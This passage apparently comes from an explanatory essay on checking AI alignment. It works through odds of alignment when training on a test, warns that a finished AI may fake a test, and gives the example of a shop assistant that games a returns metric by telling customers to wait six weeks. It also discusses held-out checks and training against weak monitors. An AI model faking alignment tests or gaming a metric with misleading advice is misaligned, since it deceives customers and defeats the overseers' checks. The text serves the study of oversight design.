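In the example, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance of alignment. Suppose training on the test makes it worthless as evidence, so the first factor falls from 9 to 1, but also raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%. The odds are then 1.5, or a 60% chance of alignment. The reply also notes that a finished AI may easily fake a test that an earlier, weaker version couldn't, which is a reason to use some tests early in training. The methods are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, so several failures in a row should make developers doubt the remaining methods on their list.

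The shop could train on thirty-day returns that another department records and keep one-year renewals out of training as a check. Training on the returns is probably worthwhile because feedback on results is likely to improve the advice a great deal. SpecBench's hidden tests could similarly expose gaming because the agents had never had a chance to optimise for them.

If renewals fall while returns look good, the shop can investigate. If it finds that the assistant has been telling customers to wait six weeks, it can have a reviewer who knows about televisions check the assistant's claims from then on. Adding the discovered cases to the training data would be quicker, but it would make renewals less useful as a check. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Once the shop rewards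 renewals directly, a rise in renewals could mean that the advice has improved or that the assistant has found another way to keep people paying. To find out which, the shop would need an even later measurement or one the assistant can't influence.
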